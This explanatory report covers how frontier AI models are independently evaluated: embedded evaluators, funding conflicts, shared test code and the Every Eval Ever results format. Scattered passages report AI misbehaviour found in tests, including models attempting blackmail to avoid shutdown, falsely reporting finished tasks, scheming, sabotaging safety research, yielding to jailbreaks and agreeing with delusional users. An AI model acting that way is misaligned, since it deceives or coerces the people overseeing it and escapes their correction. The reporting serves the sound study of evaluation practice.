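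Outside researchers tried to set the terms for embedding evaluators before the companies did. On 18 September more than 100 people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It calls for evaluators to be independent and keep full editorial control. Each company should host several organisations with different expertise and let them disagree in public. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and working terms, and should be able to speak directly to the company's board. They should be protected from lawsuits and loss of funding if they embarrass the company. They should also have the same access as senior employees who do the same kind of risk assessment, including private conversations with staff.

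The letter cites an earlier standard, AEF-1, as an example of how to write down such terms. AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, such as enough technical access to assess the characteristic being tested. METR, Transluce and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio were early adopters. The wording doesn't specify how much access is enough, which defined access levels could do.

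OpenAI published its own plan on 22 September, with four areas for assessment and seven principles. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the first area as independent review of safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is managing an activity's risks adequately. Assessors would check whether the evidence holds up, whether staff kept to the conditions, and whether training rewards deception. In another area, assessors would attack the safeguards with grey-box access. OpenAI also wants tests of how agents behave around access controls and sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them.

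On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team has six members, with company equipment and desks. OpenAI followed on 16 November, announcing in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* a pilot involving Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

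| | AI Evaluator Forum's conditions | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to senior staff doing comparable work | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk assessors | Some internal models and training processes, with a different focus for each assessor |
| Talking to staff | Private and direct | Part of Anthropic's stated model of embedding | Limited; Apollo works from a list of approved employees |
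| Control of the text | Evaluator has full editorial control | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions | OpenAI may request redactions |

NPR quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read its internal Slack messages. She said employees can tell assessors what they're missing. If someone outside the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, which would discourage most people with a complaint. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

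OpenAI's principles also give a company time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes. The Forum's five conditions include no such period, only a time-limited process for redactions. A delay makes sense when a report describes a flaw in a safeguard that attackers could exploit immediately, but much less sense when it finds that a risk is greater than the company has said, since there is nothing to fix and the public may want to know at once.

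### The first test of the no-veto promise

METR's first reports under Anthropic's new terms appeared on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competing developers move faster.

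METR had secured the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some items were hard to describe without revealing them. Much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, so readers have little basis for judging whether METR interpreted it correctly.

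The terms were still better than before. When METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 two months earlier, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, publication required OpenAI's approval. Under the new terms, Anthropic cannot block a conclusion, as *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports. But Anthropic still decides whether a passage falls into one of the agreed categories of sensitive information. The Forum's conditions alone would not have prevented the November redactions, because they also allow a company to protect critical intellectual property. Having a neutral person rule on disputed passages would make more difference than shortening the list of categories. OpenAI's protocols cover dispute resolution, but a procedure run by the company would not be neutral.

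In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It also thought it was plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold, and it published this finding even though Anthropic might not have welcomed it. NPR reported that METR's work on Anthropic's research speed prompted concern in the field and calls for new regulation.

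### Who pays, and who chooses

In many industries the audited company hires and pays its auditor, which creates the conflict of interest that Thurnherr and colleagues warned of. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for evaluators to disclose all financial ties and for urgent work on other ways of paying them. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. The Forum rules out evaluators that a developer owns, that do other significant business with it, or whose payment depends on their findings.

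METR takes no fees from the companies it evaluates. It is funded by donations from foundations and individuals and by money from the UK AI Security Institute, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. However, it accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies it evaluates. If a company withdrew this, METR would have to pay for the model use or run fewer tests, so it still depends on these companies to some extent. METR also earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI, on methods for assessing loss-of-control risk. This gives METR a public client whose interests differ from the companies', but it also means that an evaluator is helping to shape how a regulator will judge risk.

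Donations may not cover every developer and every risk, and Anthropic is also taking a commercial route. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Anthropic and the consulting firm each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture can provide staff on a scale that no non-profit evaluator is likely to match. But its main work is helping businesses and governments adopt AI, and to satisfy the Forum it would have to show that this work leaves it with no significant other business with Anthropic. Anthropic concedes that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

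Companies could also pay into a common fund under a fixed formula, with someone else distributing the money, so that no company could punish an evaluator by cancelling a contract. Some of METR's donors already pool their gifts in this way. The money in an industry fund would still come from the industry, and the fund's value would depend on who ran it. The Forum says evaluators should be confident of keeping their funding after an unflattering report, but it does not prescribe how to achieve this.

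Control over the choice of auditor can matter as much as the fee. Suppose three honest auditors, judging independently, would each have a one in two chance of rejecting a borderline safety case. A company that must accept whichever auditor it is assigned will pass half the time. If it can sound out all three and hire the most favourable, it will pass seven times in eight, because it fails only when all three would reject the case. Real auditors share methods and would agree more often, so the advantage would be smaller. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes standard terms of engagement to stop companies shopping around in this way.

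The paper also recommends cooling-off periods for people moving between companies and auditors, in both directions. An auditor hoping for a job at the company may go easy on it, and an auditor who has just left the company may be reviewing their own work. OpenAI's protocols include rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. But few people can do this work, and many of them learned it at a developer, so a long cooling-off period shrinks an already small supply of auditors.

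The paper recommends an accreditation programme for auditors, with tiers and specialties, overseen by an "auditor of auditors". This body would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US body that inspects the accountants of listed companies. It would be a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. Readers could then rely on an auditor without knowing its staff, provided that the standards distinguish good work from bad. The paper also raises the concern that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise.

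### Are the evaluators too close?

In September, Gyges (2026) made a blunter criticism in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is not a meaningful check because it isn't independent, has too few staff, and holds no power that Anthropic couldn't take back. The evidence that METR isn't independent comes from its own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre alongside people from the labs. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had dated or lived with someone at the client would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

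METR's stated policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest. Disclosure helps readers allow for bias in a report, but it doesn't remove the influence of friendships. METR's published reviews are better evidence of its independence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and found that the evidence Anthropic presented did not support it. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and its summary had counted a missing response as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion, because its own tests and the lack of any public report of such automation supported it.

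METR criticised details in both that review and the November one, and agreed that the risk was low. An honest evaluator would do this if the risk was low, but so would a captured one, so the reviews can't show which METR is. They do show that METR will say publicly that Anthropic's reasoning is poor.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators with the examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners have legal authority and the bank cannot ask them to leave. METR has access because Anthropic invited it. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Until a government acts, METR's main sanction is to say publicly that it has lost access.

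### Access is not yet evidence

An evaluator with office access and every internal document can still produce a weak evaluation. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, made this point at a conference on the day Anthropic announced its arrangement. According to EconoTimes, she said that reviewers need expertise suited to the system, that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare, and that testing the model alone may miss what its harness adds. Reproducing a result may require the model's weights, which evaluators visiting an office don't take with them when they leave.

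In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) goes further and argues that talk of verifying and auditing is premature. Auditors check claims, and she thinks companies' claims about the risk of humanity losing control of AI are not precise enough to check and don't cover all the important questions. There is no agreed method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that the model learned during training to do well on it. She wants investigators to behave like scientists, forming hypotheses about risk and looking for inventive ways to test them.

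Cotra also argues that they should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, and outside scientists, who stand to gain much less from faster progress than company employees do, could join the debate about standards. Readers could also tell a rigorous evaluator from a lenient one, which they cannot do from a verdict alone. Cotra works at METR, which does the kind of work she recommends, though she writes in a personal capacity.

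OpenAI's own documents partly support her view. OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test, with its conditions and limits stated, which is what she finds missing. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published six days after that definition, describes full safety cases as an aspiration. In it, OpenAI doubts that they could soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

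Her argument is strongest for loss of control, the risk she is writing about. Evaluators can already check many other claims, such as whether a filter stops a known attack, whether a company ran the tests its policy requires, or whether it counted its survey responses correctly, as METR did. Such audits are useful while the harder science develops, as long as nobody presents them as proof that a model is under control.

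The November redactions are a more serious problem for Cotra's position than for the auditors'. Cotra wrote that a careful reader's interpretation of METR's earlier investigation of the Hugging Face attack was about as good as her own. Six weeks after her essay appeared, METR had deeper access at Anthropic but could show readers less of what mattered. An auditor can work under those conditions because an audit relies on the public trusting a qualified person who has seen the secrets, but science as Cotra describes it can't be done that way. As evaluators gain deeper access to a company, the company will have a reason to keep more of their findings secret.

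## Shared test code and joint testing exercises

Test code is easier to share than findings from inside a company, because most of it contains no secrets about any particular model. For years, though, few organisations wrote it in a form that others could use. Apollo Research wrote in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* that moving its tests into its partners' software had been "quite painful". The UK AI Security Institute said that organisations wrote private versions of the same benchmarks, so they repeated one another's work and nobody outside reviewed the code.

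### From questions to a runnable test

In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute released *Inspect*, a free framework for writing tests that other people can run. Its introductory guide uses as its example the Sally–Anne test, which psychologists use to find out whether someone understands that another person can hold a false belief.

The dataset is a table with two columns. The input column holds a short story in which people move objects between rooms, followed by a question such as where Hannah will look for her sweater. The target column holds either the right answer or guidance for grading the response.

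The solver is the procedure that gets an answer from the model. In the example, it prompts the model to reason, collects an answer, and then prompts the model to criticise that answer. In a test of an agent, the solver is the harness.

The scorer compares the answer with the target. It can check for matching text or, as in this example, use a language model to judge the answer. To test a different developer's model, the user changes only the model's name in the command.

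Agents also need a sandbox, because they run code that nobody has checked. In a hacking exercise described by the UK AI Security Institute, for example, the agent explores a sealed-off system to look for a hidden piece of text. The sandbox protects the tester's computer and gives every tester the same starting conditions.

Shared code includes a test's settings as well as its questions. The code for this exercise, for example, lets the agent make three attempts. A model with a 40% chance of being right on each independent attempt would succeed 78% of the time with three attempts. A tester who copied the challenges from a paper and allowed only one attempt would report 40%.

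Inspect also logs every run. Users can read these logs item by item, and other software can convert them into a common format. Two testers with the same code can still get different scores, for example if they use different models to mark the answers. By comparing their logs, they can at least find where the results diverged.

### How a test gets into the public collection

Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests written for Inspect, started in May 2024 as a few examples. The institute expanded it with the Vector Institute and Arcadia Impact, a British organisation that recruits volunteer programmers. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, describe how they ran the collection when it had just over 70 tests.

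Volunteers worked for five weeks in groups of five to ten, each group under a technical manager. A volunteer chose a published benchmark and wrote a plan for its scope, scoring and verification, which the manager and another volunteer reviewed before any coding began. Pairs of volunteers then checked each other's code on part of the data. People also read the logs to make sure a leading model or a human could complete the tasks, since a broken tool looks the same as an incapable model in the final score.

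The last check was to run a leading model and compare its score with the published one. A difference of more than 5% required an investigation. Differences this large occurred fairly often, because researchers had not published details such as the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary.

Cost limited what this check could prove. Volunteers ran the whole dataset when they could, but often they used a random sample that cost at most $100 or covered 10–20% of the questions. Suppose the published score is 70% and the sample has 100 questions. The standard error is

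*√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 4.6 percentage points*

so a perfect copy of the benchmark would miss a five-point band about a quarter of the time. With 500 questions it would miss about 1.5% of the time. A small sample can also let a bad copy through, especially if the fault affects only a few unusual questions.

Even a close match shows only that the copy behaves like the original, and Abbas and colleagues found bugs in original code too. They warn that a central collection could spread an error to everyone who uses it. For consistency, they ran models without special elicitation, which suits checking code better than looking for dangerous abilities.

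### Who maintains the code

Maintaining a shared benchmark takes more work than copying it once. In September 2025 Arcadia Impact appealed to donors for $50,000 to keep Inspect Evals going. It had asked the UK AI Security Institute, which paid for the work, to fund 3 full-time posts instead of 1.5, but got 1.2 because of budget constraints and a new requirement to cover value-added tax. Arcadia estimated that it needed at least 68 hours of engineering time to meet most of its own deadlines for answering bug reports and submissions, and expected to have fewer than 45.

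Users had already noticed problems. Some, including staff at the British and American government institutes, said they didn't trust the code enough to use it without checking it themselves, which is the duplicated work the collection was supposed to end. Some tests crashed, while others kept running with a badly configured tool or gave credit for reward hacking. An update to Hugging Face software stopped some tests from working, and Arcadia warned that such updates can also change a test's behaviour without anyone noticing.

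Arcadia had a reason to emphasize these problems because it was asking for money, but they were defects in its own product. A few people who distribute charitable funds together provided the $50,000. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, thought a large funder should be giving hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. The collection is a public good, like the file formats Batzner and colleagues wrote about.

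By May 2026 Inspect Evals had more than 120 tests, and its maintainers stopped maintaining new ones in a single package. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains that since 8 May, authors have had to keep the code for a new test in their own repository and submit a short file that points to it. Adding one test can no longer break another, and authors avoid a long review.

The file must identify one exact version of the code, so that everyone who runs the listed test runs the same code. Automatic checks confirm that this version exists, that it is publicly accessible and that its name is not taken. Claude then reads the code to check whether the test can run, its description is accurate, and the code contains anything malicious, such as a program that steals passwords. A human maintainer can override Claude's objections.

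No check that can block an entry compares its scores with published ones. According to Inspect Evals, the guidelines on validity and scoring are now optional for new entries, and the maintainers plan to show users how well each test follows them. This probably suits a researcher who wants to try many tests quickly, but a government institute preparing to test an unreleased model will have to do much of the old review itself or find someone who has already done it.

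The older tests remain in the package. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* tells programmers to raise a test's version number whenever a change could affect its results. Since the release of the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) on 23 November, the maintainers have accepted code only from people they have approved in advance. Others can report faults and upload logs that demonstrate them. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, now maintains the collection.

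### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Public collections leave out tests that companies keep private, but companies can still run those tests on each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did this with their internal safety tests in June and July 2025 and published the results that August.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company also ran the same tests on its own models for comparison. All of these models were already public, and newer ones have since replaced them. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the model so that the tests could run, but left in place the refusals each model had learned in training. The results therefore describe the models rather than the products customers used.

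OpenAI (2025) found that Claude was good at keeping to its original instructions. In a test where users tried to trick a model into revealing a password, both Claude models and o3 had perfect scores. On factual questions, with web browsing switched off, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's models nearly always tried to answer, and got more answers right but also more wrong. On one of the two sets of questions, o3 and the Claude models had a similar ratio of right to wrong answers, so they differed mainly in how willing they were to guess.

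OpenAI also tested resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It took 60 forbidden requests and disguised each in about 20 ways. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's staff read the transcripts and concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader. In one case, a landlord wanted a polite way to keep out families and disabled people. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which flatly refused, but failed Opus 4, which ignored the request and listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants. The grader made such errors on OpenAI's own models too, but less often. A grader that works acceptably on its maker's models can underrate a rival's model that declines in a different style.

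OpenAI tested for scheming, meaning deception in pursuit of a goal, with 13 scenarios it had designed with Apollo Research, running each 100 times. In one, the model had an impossible programming task and could falsely report that it had finished. Overall, the two companies' models had almost the same results. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, had both the highest and the lowest rates of scheming. VentureBeat's report that both companies had found reasoning models resistant to jailbreaks simplified OpenAI's results. In a test where users badgered a model acting as a maths tutor for the answer, Sonnet 4 with reasoning switched off did much better than Opus 4 with it on.

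Anthropic focused on how models behave in long, strange conversations. According to a summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an AI investigator examined each model 50 times, for about 100 turns each time. Anthropic found o3 better behaved than its own Claude Opus 4 in most respects. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with serious crimes, often after little or no persuasion. Every model sometimes attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down, in scenarios designed to give it the motive and the opportunity. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were the most likely to end up agreeing with users who seemed delusional.

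### What a rival gets wrong

Both companies warned against using the results as a ranking. OpenAI's red-teamers had found many of the prompts by attacking OpenAI's own models, and the company then ran them on Claude, which may have different weak points. Anthropic ran most of its tests through a text-based harness that did not follow OpenAI's recommended practice and may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Some of Anthropic's tests also supplied the start of the model's answer, which outside users of OpenAI's models can't do. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to summarise and score the transcripts.

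The choice of prompts and the harness probably both favoured Claude. If so, o3's good results in Anthropic's tests are more convincing than they first appear, and Claude's narrow lead over o3 in OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions is less convincing.

To treat the models equally, OpenAI left the "developer message" out of its main comparison. OpenAI's models accept this separate message from whoever builds a product on them, but Claude had no equivalent. When OpenAI restored the message in the tutoring test, GPT-4.1's score rose above 0.75 and o3's above 0.98, so the main comparison had tested OpenAI's models in a weaker form than many customers would use.

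Commercial terms can also hinder joint testing. Anthropic does not let customers use Claude to build competing products. In August 2025 it cut off OpenAI's access for allegedly breaking this rule, though it said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. The distinction is hard to enforce, because OpenAI may also learn how to train a better model from a test that finds a weakness in Claude. Competition law is more likely to matter after the tests. Exchanging scores for models already on sale seems fairly safe legally, but two rivals that agreed to delay a release because of a bad score might have to justify the agreement to a regulator.

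Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, reported that Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI wanted such testing to become more common. The exchange does not appear to have been repeated, though The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the two companies came close to a new agreement. In September 2026, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* reported that OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google on safety measures, a much vaguer commitment than testing each other's models.

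A company can test a rival's public model without an agreement. In summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran simulations of serious misbehaviour on 14 models from six developers, including itself, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Without an agreement, though, Anthropic doesn't get the other developers' help in relaxing safeguards or their tests of Claude.

### Government institutes run the same test

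Government institutes avoid some of these difficulties because they have no models to sell. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science held its first joint exercise in November 2024, under its earlier name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. They tested its academic knowledge, its multilingual ability, and whether it invented facts that were not in a text it had been given. The exercise was a pilot, held mainly so that the institutes could learn how to work together.

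Singapore led the second exercise, in February 2025, with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They tested two downloadable models in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. More than 6,000 newly translated prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Both human annotators and a language model judged the answers.

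The strength of the models' safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and so did the reliability of the automatic judge when compared with people. These two results are hard to separate because a model that appears less safe in Telugu than in French may really be less safe, but the judge may also be less accurate in Telugu, or the translation may have changed how innocent the request sounds. The institutes recommended translations that fit the local culture, clearer instructions for human annotators, and more rigorous testing of the automatic judge's prompts.

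The same countries took part in the third exercise, which dealt with agents. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led one on cybersecurity. The institutes used tasks from public benchmarks and tested both downloadable and closed models. They were more interested in how to run such tests than in how the models scored, so the results are weak evidence of what agents can do. The Network later drew on this work for a document on best practice.

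### Three ways to divide the testing

These projects divide the work in three ways: one party tests everyone's models, two developers run their own tests on each other's models, or several testers follow one protocol. A little notation helps to compare them. Let *S(m, t)* be the score that tester *t* gives model *m*:

*S(m, t) = a(m) + b(t) + c(m, t)*

Here *a* is the model's real performance, *b* is the tester's general leniency or severity, and *c* is how well the tester's setup suits that model.

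When one party tests two models, *b* cancels out of the difference between their scores, but *c* does not. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index based on such tests on 1 December. The company gives models the same five evaluations to measure how well they refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Readers can't tell from the index whether the company's harness suits one developer's models better than another's.

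Unequal access has a similar effect. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while acting as assistants in an AI company. They could read the full reasoning of the three Claude models but not that of GPT-5, so they were less likely to spot a hidden motive in GPT-5.

When several testers run one protocol on the same model, *a* cancels instead. Any remaining difference comes from the testers and from chance, and helps a reader judge how far to trust a score from any one of them. In an exchange between developers, the tests differ, so the two sets of scores aren't on the same scale. The formula is then little help, and the transcripts are more useful.

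| Arrangement | Example | What it reveals best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One party tests everyone | Artificial Analysis; Souly and colleagues | Differences between models | The tester's own mistakes |
| Each developer tests the other's models | OpenAI and Anthropic | Failures the model's maker had not looked for; faults in the tests themselves | Fair comparisons |
| Everyone follows one protocol | The International Network | How much a score depends on who ran the test | Dangers the protocol leaves out |

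OpenAI said that Anthropic's tests covered subjects outside OpenAI's usual range, such as whistleblowing and "Bizarre Behavior". A shared protocol would have included these only if someone had thought of them beforehand. But neither company could say how much of the gap between o3 and Opus 4 came from its own harness. It would have helped if both companies had run the same test a few times.

A shared protocol also gives its writer a lot of influence, because every tester who follows it will miss the same problems. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies plan to set up a safety standards body without government oversight by early 2027. If its standards include a testing protocol, the companies will decide what testers look for in their own models.

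## A common record for evaluation results

Testers who follow different protocols can at least describe what they did in the same format. Even one company's scores on one test may not be comparable. According to *toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, OpenAI scored o1 on AIME, a mathematics competition, by taking the most common of 64 answers to each question. It used the most common of 8 answers for o3, and for GPT-5 it seems to have stopped using the most common answer and allowed tools.

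Every Eval Ever is a standard format for recording such details, with a public database of the records. The project doesn't run tests itself. The EvalEval Coalition, a community of evaluation researchers, launched it in February 2026, and Batzner and colleagues published a full account in June.

### From a log to a record

A contributor creates a record from whatever the tester has published or kept, such as a harness log, a leaderboard or a table in a paper. The contributor runs a converter, a program that copies the relevant values into standard fields. Batzner and colleagues wrote converters for HELM, EleutherAI's harness and Inspect, and volunteers have added others for public leaderboards.

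Converting results to the common format takes more than renaming fields. HELM spreads the details of one run over several files. EleutherAI's harness records whether a higher score is better, while the common format records whether a lower one is, so the converter reverses the value. Inspect may list the same model under different names depending on which service ran it, and the converter has to use a single name.

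The output is a text file with five blocks. The record below is an invented example for a test of how often a model helps with harmful requests.

| Block | Entry | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Evaluator | Example Institute |
| | Evaluator relationship | Third party |
| Model | Name | examplelab/model-a |
| | Access mode | The developer's online service |
| Configuration | Harness | Inspect, with version number |
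| | Temperature | 0.7 |
| | Maximum answer length | Not recorded |
| Results | Score | 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| | Direction | Lower is better |
| | Uncertainty | Standard error 0.023, from 200 requests |
| Instance-level data | Companion file | 200 prompts, answers and individual scores |

The access mode matters because the same model can give different answers on different hosting services. Recording the direction prevents misreading, because 0.12 is a fairly good result if it is the share of harmful requests the model helped with, but a poor one if it is the share of programming tasks it completed. Given the standard error, the true rate is probably between about 7.5% and 16.5%. Because the maximum answer length is missing, a reader can't tell whether a limit cut off some answers before they became harmful.

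A validation program then checks that the file has the required fields, that each value has the right type, and that any companion file exists. It warns about likely duplicates but doesn't reject them. After that, a maintainer reviews the submission and adds it to the database, which Hugging Face hosts. These checks would catch a temperature entered as a word, but they wouldn't catch a temperature entered as 0.7 when the tester had used 1.0.

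Converters can also introduce errors. If an answer has no numerical score, the converter for EleutherAI's harness gives it a zero and marks it as wrong in the companion file. Anyone recalculating the result from that file would count a question that the software failed to score as one the model got wrong.

### Gaps, contradictions and mistakes

The format requires only a few fields, because a stricter rule would have excluded many existing results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) points out that documentation which evaluators have to fill in by hand has never been widely adopted. But with so few required fields, a score submitted with almost no context can still pass validation.

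About 40 researchers gave structured feedback on the format, and about 110 commented less formally. A detail got its own field only if someone already reported it, most contributors thought readers needed it, and other testers could be expected to supply it. Everything else goes into a free-form field, which is harder to search.

When two results contradict each other, the database keeps both, and the maintainers don't rule on which of two valid methods is correct. For example, the two MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B are separate records, each labelled with its harness. Every run gets a random identifier, because no fixed list of settings can establish that two runs are the same evaluation, so anyone analysing the data has to remove duplicates. The EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary* from July 2026 mentions an earlier fault with identifiers, in which two different sets of questions produced the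 same file name.

Nobody may overwrite a record once the maintainers have accepted it, since that would change the data behind any study that had already used it. To correct a typing error, a contributor adds a new record, and the maintainers link the old one to it. If the underlying data were faulty, the maintainers mark the record as retracted and give a reason, but don't delete it.

Batzner and colleagues consider a harder case, in which an agent's developers complain that a leaderboard tested it with an outdated harness. The maintainers would keep the leaderboard's score, mark it as disputed and invite the developers to submit a new run. No one had disputed a record by the time of the paper, so these procedures were still a proposal. They also depend on users reading the marks, because someone who downloads only the scores will count a retracted result like any other.

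### What the missing fields show

On 4 May 2026 the database contained roughly 230,000 results, for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, from 31 reporting formats. A later guide, the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, gives nearly the same totals. The number of models is too high because the database counts different spellings of the same name as separate models. "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", for example, are two entries with about 600 runs each. alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, supplied 71% of the results.

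The most striking gap concerns the inference platform, meaning the service that ran the model. Contributors marked it as unknown or left it out in 98% of rows. Yet Batzner and colleagues also report that, averaged across the 31 formats, 27% of rows do name the platform. The figures differ because one gives every row equal weight and the other gives every format equal weight. If format *i* supplies *n(i)* rows and names the platform in a share *f(i)* of them, then

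*row-weighted share = Σ n(i) · f(i) / Σ n(i)*

*format-weighted share = Σ f(i) / 31*

Suppose one format supplies 900 rows and never includes the platform's name, while another supplies 100 rows and always does. The row-weighted share is 10%, which is the chance that a score picked at random comes with the platform's name. The format-weighted share is 50%, which is the average across formats when each counts equally, however many rows it supplied.

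Mixing row-weighted and format-weighted figures can mislead. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reported that model providers identified the platform 2% of the time and gave the temperature less than 25% of the time. The platform figure is row-weighted and the temperature figure is format-weighted, which makes the platform look much worse documented. When each format counts equally, the shares are 27% for the platform and 23% for the temperature. On the same measure, testers give the maximum answer length 23% of the time and the model's licence 3% of the time.

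### Turning records into something people can read

Software can search these files easily, but an official deciding whether to rely on a score needs something easier to read. Evaluation Cards, a website by the same coalition, combines the records with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. To decide what readers needed, Reuel and colleagues reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed about a dozen engineers, evaluators and policy staff.

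The site files each score under a path with up to five levels: family, composite, benchmark, split and metric. A family is a group of related benchmarks, a composite combines several benchmarks under one name, and a split is a part of a benchmark, such as algebra questions. A claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" turns out to rest on this path:

*MATH family → Artificial Analysis → MATH-500 → advanced maths → accuracy*

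A reader can then see that the score covers one part of one version of the test. For safety tests, this detail can change the conclusion. If a model refuses 99% of harmful requests in nine categories and 50% in a tenth, its average across the ten is 94.1%. That average would hide a serious weakness if the tenth category were biological weapons.

The boundaries between levels aren't entirely settled. Reuel and colleagues treat MMLU-Pro as a single benchmark, while the EvalEval Coalition's *Quickstart* guide calls it a composite.

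Each score also comes with four signals, which the site works out automatically.

| Signal | What a reader wants to know | What the site checks |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Could someone else rerun the test? | Whether the record gives the necessary settings |
| Completeness | How well documented is the benchmark? | How much of a 28-field description exists |
| Provenance | Who reported the score? | The evaluator's relationship to the developer, plus risk labels for the benchmark |
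| Comparability | Can two scores be set side by side? | Whether reported scores differ by more than 5% of the scale |

The signals carry no grades or pass marks. The completeness of a benchmark *b* is a plain average,

*C(b) = (1/28) · Σ s(f, b)*

where *s* is 1 for a field *f* that someone has filled in, 0 for an empty one, and a fraction for a field with several parts. A benchmark can therefore score well with a full but poor description.

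The EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed* explains that the reproducibility signal now covers eight items, including the harness version, the test set and the temperature or similar settings. The site flags a result if any item that applies to it is missing. It checks the number of attempts only for agents, so OpenAI could have left out whether an AIME score came from 64 answers or 8 without being flagged for it. If nothing in a record shows whether the test involved an agent, the site skips the items specific to agents, so a tester who used an agent gets an easier check by not saying so.

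Readers can choose between two views of the same records. The research view lists missing settings and differences between setups. The summary view, which is the default, describes a missing setting in plain words: "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." One policy staff member interviewed for the project said it saved a huge amount of time.

The summary view simplifies too much when a model has several results on a benchmark, because it shows their median. LLaMA 65B's scores of 63.7 and 48.8, for example, would become their midpoint, 56.25, which nobody obtained. The EvalEval Coalition promises in *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* that the site never silently merges developers' and outsiders' results, but a reader of the summary view has to notice that the number is a median and then switch views to find the original scores.

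### An audit of public reporting

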